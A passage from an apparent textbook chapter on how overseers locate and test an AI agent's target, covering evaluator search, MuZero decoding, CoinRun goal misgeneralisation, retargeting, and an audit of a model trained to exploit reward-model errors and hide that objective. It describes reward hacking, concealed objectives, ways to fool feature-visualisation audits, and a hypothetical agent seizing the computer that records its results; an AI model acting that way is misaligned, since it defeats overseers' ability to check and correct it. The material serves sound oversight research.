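Bush and colleagues studied this problem in their own network with 200 levels in which one box starts beside a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box waits at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target immediately earns a reward of 1 but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never place the other box or collect the 10 for finishing. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time, but it solved the vast majority when it could wait before moving. When the researchers edited its activations to represent a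 later step into the corridor, it solved some of the levels without waiting. The way the effect varied between layers led them to suspect that the network checks for conflicts between plans in or just after its second layer.

An overseer would want to find that check, because it may be where the network gives up a quick reward to solve the whole level. Until someone finds it, we won't know how the network weighs one box against four, even though this planner is unusually well understood. Its apparent target also depends on how much time it has to compute before it moves. An overseer who only saw it play without waiting time might conclude that its goal is to get the nearest box onto a target square as soon as possible.

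## Searching for the inputs that score highest

Unlike the Sokoban network, some agents have a single output that scores a finished outcome. Once an overseer has found this output and confirmed that the agent uses its scores to choose between plans, the next task is to find the inputs that score highest. In the hand-built maze, the overseer could try all 15,625 inputs. That is impossible for an agent that plays Atari games, which might receive greyscale images of 84×84 pixels with 256 possible shades per pixel. The number of possible images has about 17,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like static.

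### What to search over

Raw observations, such as screen images or board positions, are the easiest inputs to read. The Crafter critic and AlphaZero's value head take them directly. In a planner, however, the evaluator scores predicted outcomes, which may exist only as internal variables of the world model. An overseer who feeds such an agent an image learns how the agent scores the present situation, but has to assume that it scores predicted situations the same way.

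Searching over the internal variables avoids that assumption, because the overseer sets the evaluator's inputs directly. There are also usually fewer internal variables than pixels. But the search returns a list of numbers that someone has to translate into a state of the world, and many such lists don't correspond to any state.

The overseer can also use a generator, a separate network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic state. A person can then look at every result. However, a generator mostly produces states like the ones in its training data.

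### Why internal variables may resist translation

MuZero shows how hard the translation can be. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) summarises the program as three functions:

s⁰ = h(observations so far)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

In MuZero, the function h turns observations into an internal state s⁰. The function g takes an internal state and an action a, and predicts a reward r and the next internal state. The function f takes any internal state and gives move probabilities p and a value v. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero is trained to produce accurate rewards, values and policies, not to reconstruct observations perfectly, so its internal states need not resemble a readable board.

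The theory behind such models comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They compare models by their Bellman updates. For a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number, the update is:

new v(s) = E[ r + γv(s′) ]

The average is over the actions π might take and the states s′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

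Suppose a door leads to a red room, and v assigns 5 to both the red room and a blue room. With γ at 0.9 and no reward for going through the door, the update is 4.5. A model that wrongly predicts the blue room also gives 4.5, so it is value equivalent to the correct model. If we add a second function that assigns 5 to the red room and 3 to the blue room, the correct model gives 4.5 under that function and the wrong model gives 2.7, so the two are no longer value equivalent.

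Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that requiring all of them leaves only a perfect model. But the set can shrink slowly. In a maze with 25 squares and four moves, the full table of transition probabilities has 25 × 4 × 24 = 2,400 free numbers. If the rewards are known, the paper's formula for m independent policies and k independent functions allows up to 25 × (100 − mk) free numbers to remain, so four policies and five functions could leave as many as 2,000.

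Value-equivalent models can also ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes. A maze planner's world model might omit the gem. This does little harm if the overseer only wants to know the target, since the evaluator can't score what its inputs leave out. But the highest-scoring internal state would then describe many different situations. If the mouse destroys the gem on its way to the star, the overseer couldn't tell from the model.

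In practice, MuZero's models fall short even of value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied 30 agents trained on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 trained on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own behaviour, and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

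They also ran the search without the value network and without the policy, which normally steers the search towards familiar actions. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. An overseer who searches a world model for high scores also lacks this guidance, and so may spend most of the search where the model's predictions are worst.

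### Decoding predicted states

One remedy is to train a decoder, a network that turns internal states back into pictures. Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). The decoder didn't greatly change how well the agents played. In Go, the agent had an Elo rating of 1,089 with the decoder and 1,000 without it. In Breakout, it averaged 359 points with the decoder and 383 without it.

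In Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions. They stayed fairly accurate for a few predicted moves but became blurry by the twentieth. The decoded Atari pictures were worse, and in Breakout the ball was missing even when the model hadn't predicted anything. An overseer who decoded a high-scoring Breakout state would not see the ball, even though the score could depend on where it was.

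Guei and colleagues also decoded the states that MuZero considers during its search. In one Gomoku search, some of these states were impossible. One state had a stone placed on an occupied point, and in others, play had continued after Black had already won. Several of the states after Black's win had higher values for Black than a legal position in the same search. MuZero can still play well because these values usually agree with the real result, but a search for the highest value could easily return a position that no game can reach.

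Guei and colleagues trained the decoder alongside the agent. Another group tried to decode the states that an ordinary network represents during a single decision. They started with the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules, and trained a recurrent network to predict how many cells would be alive after a few steps. They trained the decoder to reproduce only the starting grid, with an extra loss that pushed its other outputs to look like real grids. When they applied it to the network's intermediate activations, the decoded grids resembled the true intermediate grids, with average correlations from 0.73 to 0.93 across seven combinations of game length and network length.

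The same approach failed on a chess network of the AlphaZero type. The researchers trained a decoder to recover the current board from the first layer, and the board after the chosen move from the last layer that the policy and value heads share. When applied to the layers in between, the decoder usually produced the current board with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random. For some layers its output showed legal queen moves, but not consistently. The failure means either that the network doesn't search or that the decoder can't recover its search.

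The researchers doubt that their method will work on realistic networks, because a planner can use more abstract descriptions than those in its input. Someone who plans to drive to work doesn't picture every turn in the road. The Game of Life network was also an easier case than most agents. It was trained in part to count the cells in the starting grid, which encouraged it to store early and late grids in the same format, and it only had to simulate a process, not choose between plans.

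### The search as an optimisation problem

Whatever the inputs are, an overseer who simply maximises the evaluator f will often get nonsense. One solution is to subtract a penalty:

result = the x for which f(x) − λR(x) is largest

Here x is the input, R(x) measures how implausible it is, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. The choice of λ can change the answer. Suppose the evaluator is mx + my − 10, which prefers the top right corner of the 5×5 maze but keeps rising beyond the grid. If the mouse is usually near the middle in the recorded mazes, the overseer might choose R = (mx − 3)² + (my − 3)². Each coordinate of the result is then 3 + 1/(2λ):

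| λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | (8,8) |
| 0.25 | (5,5) |
| 0.5 | (4,4) |

Only λ = 0.25 gives the corner that the mouse goes to. A weaker penalty lets the search leave the maze, and a stronger one pulls the result towards whatever is common in the recordings. A better R would be zero on the grid and, outside it, equal the number of squares past the edge. Any λ above 1 would then give the corner, but the overseer would need to know where the edge is.

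With a generator G, the overseer searches over its input z instead:

result = G(z), for the z at which f(G(z)) is largest

This removes the need to define plausibility, but the generator's training data now matter as much as R did. If every maze in those data had the star in the top right corner, the generator would almost never draw it anywhere else, and the results couldn't distinguish V from V′, the rival function that favours that corner.

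### Ways to search

| Method | What the overseer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | A small, finite set of inputs | Nothing in that set |
| Ranking recorded states | A large collection of recordings | States that never occurred in them |
| Controlled edits | Features that can be changed separately | Features that nobody thinks to change |
| Gradient ascent | The weights, and inputs that can vary smoothly | Higher peaks elsewhere |
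| Evolutionary search | Only the scores | Higher peaks elsewhere |

Ranking recorded states is the safest place to start, because every state in the ranking actually occurred. Controlled edits, such as the inventory swaps in the Crafter study, show which features raise the score, but they are not a search for the highest-scoring input.

Gradient ascent repeatedly changes the input a little in whatever direction raises the score fastest. Suppose we run it on V, starting with the mouse at (1,1), the star at (2,3) and the gem at (4,2). The mouse and star move towards each other at the same speed and meet at (1.5, 2). The score there is 0, the highest possible, although no maze has a column 1.5. The gem stays at (4,2) because moving it doesn't affect the score.

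An evolutionary search makes random changes to a collection of inputs, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. It suits inputs that change in whole steps, such as a Sokoban board, where a box is either on a square or not. The overseer can also allow only legal changes, so that every candidate is a possible board. The method needs many evaluations, however.

Both methods can stop at a local optimum, an input that scores higher than its neighbours but not highest overall. For example, a corridor of ten squares might have a prize worth 3 on square 2 and another worth 5 on square 9. An evaluator scores each square by subtracting its distance to each prize from that prize's value and taking the higher result. Gradient ascent ends at the smaller prize if it starts on squares 1 to 4, and at the larger one if it starts on squares 5 to 10. Five random starts would all miss the larger prize only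 about 1% of the time. With thousands of inputs, though, the region that leads to the highest peak may be so small that no start lands in it.

### Generated states for game agents

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) first tried gradient ascent on the pixels, using several standard ways to make the images look natural. The resulting images were far from anything in the games, so they trained a generator for each agent on 10,000 frames of its play and combined it with a penalty.

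A generator that simply copies frames tends to lose small objects, such as the ball in Pong, because they cover very few pixels. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the pixels that mattered most to the agent's choice. They also trained the generator so that the agent would produce the same outputs for the copy as for the original. To test the generator, they let the agents play while seeing only its copies. The table gives average scores over 20 games.

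| Game | Real frames | Copies from an ordinary generator | Copies from their generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

The copies preserved what the agent needed in Pong and Atlantis, but in Q*bert the agent's score fell by half. A search through the Q*bert generator could therefore miss details that affect the agent's evaluation.

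Most of the agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate a Q-value for each action and normally take the action with the highest value. The researchers searched for states where one action had a very high value, where all actions had high values, where all actions had low values, and where the best and worst actions had very different values. In every search, the penalty kept the generator's input close to the range used in its training.

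Their clearest finding came from Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When they searched for states that gave a high value to a particular action, many of the results showed very little oxygen. Going up is the only sensible choice in such a state, but the searches for all the other actions produced these states too. The researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface, and when they watched it play, they found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions. They acknowledge that someone could have found this flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but say that looking at a handful of generated ones is much easier.

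They also trained an agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully, then searched for states from which the agent expected a low return. The 16 results they show include other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but no pedestrian about to be hit. In a version of the simulator where pedestrians crossed without looking, the same agent ran them over.

This second test confirms that the agent was dangerous, but not that the search revealed why. Careful pedestrians rarely step in front of a car, so if the generator learned from the same environment, it may have been unable to draw a near-collision, whatever value the agent would have assigned to one. In 73% of the generated states, more than a fifth of the pixels differed from the closest training frame. This shows that the generator can produce new arrangements of familiar objects, but not that it can produce a new kind of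 event.

### Finding what moves a critic's prediction

Attribution estimates how much each part of an ordinary observation raises or lowers an output. *Understanding RL Vision* applies it to an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game where the player must reach a coin. It traces the critic's prediction back to a hidden layer and separates the parts of the picture that predict success from those that predict failure. The hidden layer has too many channels to inspect individually, so the method groups them into a small number of features, which turn out to detect objects in the game.

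An overseer can therefore list the objects that the critic responds to without generating unnatural images. But attribution, like other methods, has trouble distinguishing two things that always appear together. The coin in CoinRun is normally at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on such levels learned to run to the end, and usually ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. On ordinary levels, attribution could highlight the coin even if the agent is only trying to reach the end of the level.

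To separate the two, the overseer has to move the coin and measure the attribution again. The overseer should first choose the features on ordinary levels, because features chosen on the altered levels might matter only there.

### Every one-word answer to a reward model

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses, so researchers don't have to locate the evaluator. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They scored every token (a word or piece of text) in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of these models have about 128,000 tokens and others have about 256,000.

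Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The smaller one gave its highest scores to versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The larger one scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers suggest that these words often appeared in responses that people had rejected as harmful, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

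They then compared the models with people, using about 1.8 million choices that 12,515 visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation between a model and the visitors was 0.29, which means they ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way. Two reward models ordered about 78% the same way. Five models ranked "unconditional love" first, but one ranked "sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, so some disagreement is to be expected.

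Some of the scores had little to do with the question. Common words tended to score higher. For the prompt about the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. A few answers scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever, including "depends" and the obscure word "sonder", which means the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. An overseer who asked only one of the two questions might mistakenly conclude that the model values "sonder" highly.

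The search is complete only for one-token answers, because two-token answers would require at least 16 billion evaluations. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a method that swaps one token at a time, guided by gradients. A three-token answer built around the word "LIFE" scored 9.4 with the smallest model, about twice the score of the best single token. For a longer answer about the best thing ever, a search that started from a row of x's found a text that scored 9.7, and one that started from a sensible sentence found a different text that scored 9.3. Both texts were only half grammatical. The second search evidently stopped at a local optimum, and the first may have too.

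A language model trained with one of these reward models doesn't necessarily share its preferences. The finished model runs without the reward model, and developers usually penalise it during training for straying too far from its original behaviour. The reward model is the evaluator only in a system that uses it to choose, such as one that writes ten answers and sends the user the highest-scoring one.

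### High scores that come from flaws

Researchers who study image networks have long used gradient ascent to find out what a unit responds to, a technique called feature visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show how badly it can mislead. They took a unit that responds to feathers and built a small circuit around it, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that appear during gradient ascent. The circuit passes on the signal for feathers when the input is a photograph and the signal for doughnuts when it is an artificial image. Gradient ascent therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, although the unit still responds to feathers in photographs.

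Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of a network, and its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units in a layer produce almost the same image without changing its accuracy. A developer who wanted to hide an agent's target could alter its evaluator in a similar way. They conclude that an outside auditor can't rely on the technique if someone else trained the network.

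The problem also occurs, in a milder form, in networks that nobody has tampered with. For each class in an ordinary image network, the researchers compared the activations caused by photographs with those caused by the feature visualisation. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat resembled those for the cat visualisation about as little as they resembled those for photographs of other things. The similarity rose only in the last third, so the network reached the visualisation's high score through different intermediate activations from those it used for photographs.

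Even finding the exact input that scores highest reveals little about the rest of a function. Geirhos and colleagues consider someone who knows a function's highest and lowest points and has to predict its value elsewhere. Always guessing the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than half the range. For V, which runs from −8 to 0, the midpoint is −4. They prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if the function is known to rise steadily with each input. So an overseer who knows the best outcome still can't predict which of two lesser outcomes the agent would choose.

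Researchers can test how often such searches succeed by planting a flaw and seeing whether people can find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types in image networks. A trojan is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. They tested 16 tools that highlight the important parts of existing images and seven methods that generate new images. They argue that interpretability tools have rarely found unknown bugs partly because so many of the tools depend on a particular dataset, which may not contain the trigger. An overseer could run the same kind of test on an agent by training its evaluator to favour some odd outcome and asking a colleague to search the evaluator for it.

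A flaw that gives a state a high score matters if the agent can bring that state about, because the planner will then choose it, whether or not anybody meant the evaluator to favour it. The flaw in the evaluator mx + my − 10 does no harm in the 5×5 maze, but in a 7×7 maze the mouse can reach (7,7), and it will go there.

### How far exact search can go

Even a cleverer algorithm probably couldn't always find the true maximum for a network of ReLU units in a reasonable time. A problem called 3-SAT involves a row of switches and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is off". The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. No known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

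An evaluator can contain this problem. Let each input x run from 0 for off to 1 for on. For the rule above, add this to the score:

1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

It is 0 if the switches are set to off, off and on, the only setting that breaks the rule, and 1 otherwise. For each switch, the score also subtracts x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when the switch is fully on or off and positive in between. With 50 rules, the score reaches 50 only if some setting obeys all of them. Anyone who could always find the exact maximum of such a network could therefore solve 3-SAT, so the task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT and many problems like it.

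That result concerns the worst case, and small networks are often manageable. Once we fix which units are active and which output zero, the network is a linear function, and standard methods find its maximum quickly. But the number of combinations can reach about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100. Verification tools, which prove facts about a network for whole sets of inputs, save time by calculating bounds that rule out many combinations at once.

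A bound proves that no input to the hand-built evaluator scores higher than the maximisers already found. If every coordinate lies between 1 and 5, each of the four hidden units lies between 0 and 4. V is minus their sum, so it can't exceed 0, which the maximisers reach. This holds even if the mouse and star can be between squares.

The cost C is the sum itself, and the same calculation shows only that C can't exceed 16, though its true maximum is 8. The bound is loose because the calculation doesn't account for the mouse being unable to be both left and right of the star. If a tool splits the problem into four cases, by whether the mouse is left or right of the star and above or below it, at most two units are active in each case, and the bound becomes 8.

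An upper bound on the score is useful even when nobody knows the exact maximum. If the best input found so far scores 7.8 and a tool proves that no input scores above 8, the overseer can be confident that the search hasn't missed anything much better. In large networks, the bound may be thousands of times higher than any score found, which makes it little help. The proof also covers only the set of inputs that the overseer has described. The overseer can easily write a list of inequalities that covers every position on a grid, but would struggle to do the same for every possible street.

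### Telling an artefact from a preference

When a search returns something strange, the overseer needs to find out whether the agent favours that state or the search has exploited a quirk of the network. The overseer can start by rerunning the search from many different inputs. In the maze, the gem would end up somewhere different each time, while the mouse and star would always be together. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the agent favours the state, because every run can exploit the same flaw.

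The overseer can also compare a maximiser's activations with recorded ones. Geirhos and colleagues found that artificial images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, and one of their tricks depends on this difference. A maximiser that drives units far beyond their recorded range is therefore suspect. They also compared the routes that images take through the network, and the overseer can do the same with maximisers. A maximiser that shows a diamond within reach should activate roughly the same units as recorded states that do. They stress that passing this check doesn't make a result trustworthy, although failing it is a warning.

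When the inputs are internal variables, the overseer can check a high-scoring state by decoding it into a picture and giving the picture to the agent's own encoder. If the original state scores 9 and the new one scores 2, most of the score must have come from something that the picture doesn't show. That could be an artefact or a detail that the decoder loses, like the ball in Breakout. Doing the same with some recorded states shows how much of the score usually remains.

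Repairing the maximiser is often most informative. If a search of the Crafter critic returned a state with a diamond within reach and only an iron pickaxe in the inventory, the overseer could add the items a player would normally have by then. The total score would probably fall, as it usually did in the inventory swaps. If removing the diamond from the repaired state still lowers the score, the critic's response to the diamond doesn't depend on the impossible inventory. If removing it makes no difference, the original score came from the odd combination of diamond and inventory.

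## Stating the target and testing the statement

After searching an evaluator and discarding the artefacts, an overseer has a collection of high-scoring outcomes. To turn these into a claim about the agent's target, the overseer has to state what the outcomes have in common in a form that the agent's behaviour could contradict.

### From high-scoring outcomes to a prediction

Suppose every high-scoring outcome from a maze agent shows the mouse on a yellow diagonal line. The walls, the line's position and the mouse's starting point can all vary without changing the score, so the overseer leaves them out of the description. The agent may be seeking yellow things or lines, and the remaining description supports either statement.

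The statements imply different behaviour in a maze that contains a yellow gem and a red line. Langosco and colleagues used such mazes to test an agent they had trained to reach yellow lines. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there), so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

Before running the test, the overseer should write down the prediction and the result that would refute it. "The mouse will go to the gem in at least three quarters of these mazes" is a better prediction than "The mouse likes yellow", which is hard to refute because the overseer can explain away almost any result, for example by blaming a visit to the red line on a confusing maze.

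### The best outcome the agent thinks it can reach

A planner chooses between the outcomes it predicts for the plans it considers. The highest-scoring input may not be among them. In the notation used earlier, where e is the evaluation function and m(s, p) is the outcome that the world model predicts for plan p from state s:

unrestricted maximiser = the x for which e(x) is largest

outcome the agent pursues = m(s, p), for the considered plan p that makes e(m(s, p)) largest

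Take the hand-built maze planner, with the mouse at (1,1) and the star at (5,5), and let a wall seal off the whole top row. The unrestricted maximiser still has the mouse on the star. What the mouse does depends on its world model and on how far ahead it plans:

| The planner | Best predicted outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the wall and considers plans of up to eight moves | Mouse at (5,4), just below the star | −1 |
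| Wrongly believes the wall has a gap in column 1 | Mouse on the star | 0 |
| Knows about the wall but considers only three moves | Mouse at (4,1), (3,2), (2,3) or (1,4) | −5 |

In the second case, the mouse will walk up column 1 and run into the wall at (1,4). An overseer who searched only the outcomes that are really possible would miss this. The overseer has to restrict the search to outcomes the agent believes are possible, even where the agent is mistaken.

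The agent also has to generate a plan before it can choose it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah makes this point in a comment on John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah finds it plausible that a model would consider ten plans, or a million, and pick the best. In that case, he says, most of what matters is which plans the model generated. An evaluator might give its highest score to an outcome that the plan generator never proposes.

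The unrestricted maximiser is still worth knowing, because an agent's options can grow. Imagine an agent whose evaluator gives 3 to finishing its assigned work and 9 to taking control of the computer that records its results. While the computer is out of reach, the agent works diligently. We can predict this from the reachable maximiser, but not what the agent will do once someone gives it the computer's password. The overseer should therefore repeat the restricted search with options the agent might acquire.

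### Situations that separate rival targets

CoinRun provides the best-known case of rival targets coming apart. Because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall, an agent that reliably got there could have been after the coin or the wall, or could simply have been moving right. Two changes to the level separate these possibilities:

| Statement | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall that the agent can pass through |
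|---|---|---|
| It seeks the coin | Goes to the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
| It seeks the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| It moves right | Runs past the coin | Carries on through the wall |

The agent tends to run past the coin when the coin has been moved, which is evidence against the coin being its target. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

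They also examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. It assigned much higher value to the end of a level than to anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An overseer who mistook this critic for the agent's evaluator would have wrongly predicted all 114 times that the agent would stop there, because the same training run had produced an actor and a critic with different targets.

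A behavioural test like this needs a baseline, because an agent that runs right will collect many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it.

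The failure goes away if training includes enough variety. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and could then handle coins placed anywhere. But someone had to think of varying the coin's position, and reading the evaluator is supposed to suggest such ideas.

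In this case, the best clue to the agent's target may be what its internal state lacks. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no evaluator that reads this state could score outcomes by whether the agent has the coin, and an overseer could rule out the coin as a target without moving the coin.

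### Editing the evaluator

In a second kind of test, the overseer changes the evaluator and checks whether behaviour changes to match. For example, swapping the star's and the gem's weights in the hand-built planner should send the mouse to the gem instead of the star. The overseer should also confirm that the world model still places the star correctly, since a mouse that has lost track of the star might reach the gem by chance. Random edits of the same size give a baseline for comparison.

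The nearest thing to this in a trained network is how Mini and colleagues redirected their mouse. They changed one activation out of 32,768 and measured how readily the mouse walked straight to the corresponding square. Their measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the way, so 1 would mean the mouse was certain to go there. Across 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, it averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 cheese-tracking channels edited. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were harder to target, as one would expect if the mouse had a separate tendency to go to that corner.

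They also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Across 100 mazes, subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there, while subtracting it had no effect.

If the cheese vector controlled how much the network valued cheese, adding it and subtracting it should both have worked. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often has the same effect as keeping the network from perceiving the cheese. This suggests the subtraction changed what the mouse believed about the maze, not how it scored outcomes. An overseer who tried only subtraction could easily have concluded that the vector represented the value the network put on cheese.

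### Retargeting the search

Wentworth proposes using such edits to align an AI, as well as to test a claim about it. He assumes that the AI has internal concepts matching the ones people care about, and that it has learned a general-purpose search that can pursue different targets. The developer would find the search and the concept they want the AI to aim at, then rewire the search to point to that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

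If retargeting worked, the developer would set the target directly and no longer need to worry that training had produced the wrong one, though they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed search became capable enough to cause trouble.

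Shah objects that a search fast enough to be useful will depend on heuristics specific to the old goal. His example is A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the routes with the lowest sum of the cost so far and a heuristic estimate of the cost remaining. If the heuristic was tuned to the star, the search will keep exploring routes towards the star after the goal is changed to the gem. Another commenter gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its table of solved endgames records who wins, so the table would be no use to someone who wanted the engine to maximise the number of pawns it ever has.

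Wentworth replies that a system can generate heuristics for a new goal automatically by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any pair of points. Such heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. The hand-built planner illustrates both views. Its distance formula works just as well when the gem's coordinates replace the star's, but if it had memorised a list of the exact number of moves from each position to a fixed star, it would need to learn a new list for the gem.

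Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly because they had different kinds of system in mind. Shah was imagining a program that consists entirely of a search for one fixed goal, and saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth had in mind a search that the system also uses to solve smaller problems along the way. Such a search has to accept many goals, and he wants to change only the outermost one. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expects real systems to be more closely tuned to their training and to rely less on search.

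The Sokoban network gives each of them some support. Its plan extension kernels work for any box and any target square, as Wentworth would hope. But the kernels that start and stop routes are specific to Sokoban's goal, so changing a single setting could not make the network pursue a different kind of goal.

For an overseer who only wants to test a statement, the dispute affects how to interpret a failed edit. If the mouse ignores the gem after the edit, the overseer may still have found the right evaluator but left the old heuristics in place. Testing in mazes small enough for the planner to consider every plan removes most of this ambiguity, because it then doesn't need heuristics. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay observes that detecting a search and its target would be valuable even if retargeting never worked, because developers could retrain the system and check again.

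### Other routes to the same answer

Colognese's shortcut, a probe that predicts outcomes from all of the agent's activations, learns only the distinctions in its training data. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the agent nearly always reaches the coin, so a probe could predict that outcome every time and rarely be wrong.

Inference from behaviour has the same weakness, but it requires no access to the network and can at least show whether an agent is pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. One averages over agents with different goals, and the other averages over "devices", which are fixed policies with no goal. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that one policy was goal-directed. That policy had learned to reach a fixed square and still went there after the goal moved. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which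 had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The same calculation gives a probability for each possible goal. Langosco and colleagues warn that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is hard to say in advance how likely each goal is.

The easiest way to look for a language model's target is to read the model's own explanations of its decisions. How useful this is depends on whether those explanations are accurate, which *Pando* (2026) tests. The experimenters trained language models to make decisions using a randomly generated decision tree. Some models explained their decisions faithfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave misleading ones. An investigating agent saw ten questions and answers, with or without the output of interpretability tools, and had to predict further decisions. When explanations were faithful, the agent did at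 least as well by prompting alone as with any tool that used the model's internals. When explanations were absent or misleading, some of these tools helped, especially one that uses gradients to measure which parts of the input affect the output.

Inspecting internals is therefore most useful when an overseer can't trust what the model writes. *Pando* also warns that in experiments where the model would have revealed the answer in conversation, an internal tool may appear to help only because it prompted better questions.

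### Auditing a model with a planted objective

The most direct way to compare these routes is to give investigators a model whose objective someone else knows. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise, in which one group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and four other teams investigated it without knowing how it had been trained.

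The first group invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 through documents and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited errors from the remaining five. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the belief that reward models give them high scores, so this is good evidence that the model had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this objective.

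The four teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one had no access to the data. After a period of open investigation, all four were told of one odd behaviour and asked to find its cause and other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with data succeeded. During the investigation, investigators catalogued strange responses and asked the model to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening words of some answers to suggest a private scratchpad, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

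The fastest team needed only one researcher, working for 90 minutes. That researcher used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret than single neurons. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours, checked which features became active, and found training documents about reward-model errors that activated the same features.

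Anthropic first thought this method was extracting hidden knowledge, but later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompt worked equally well. The autoencoder did better when starting from a recipe with misplaced chocolate. A text search finds only more recipes, but the active features included some about reward-model errors. Turning these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is close to the editing test above, although nobody identified an evaluator or searched for its maximiser.

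Four teams are too few to rank the methods, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the exercise. Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the same game.

### The audits of 2026

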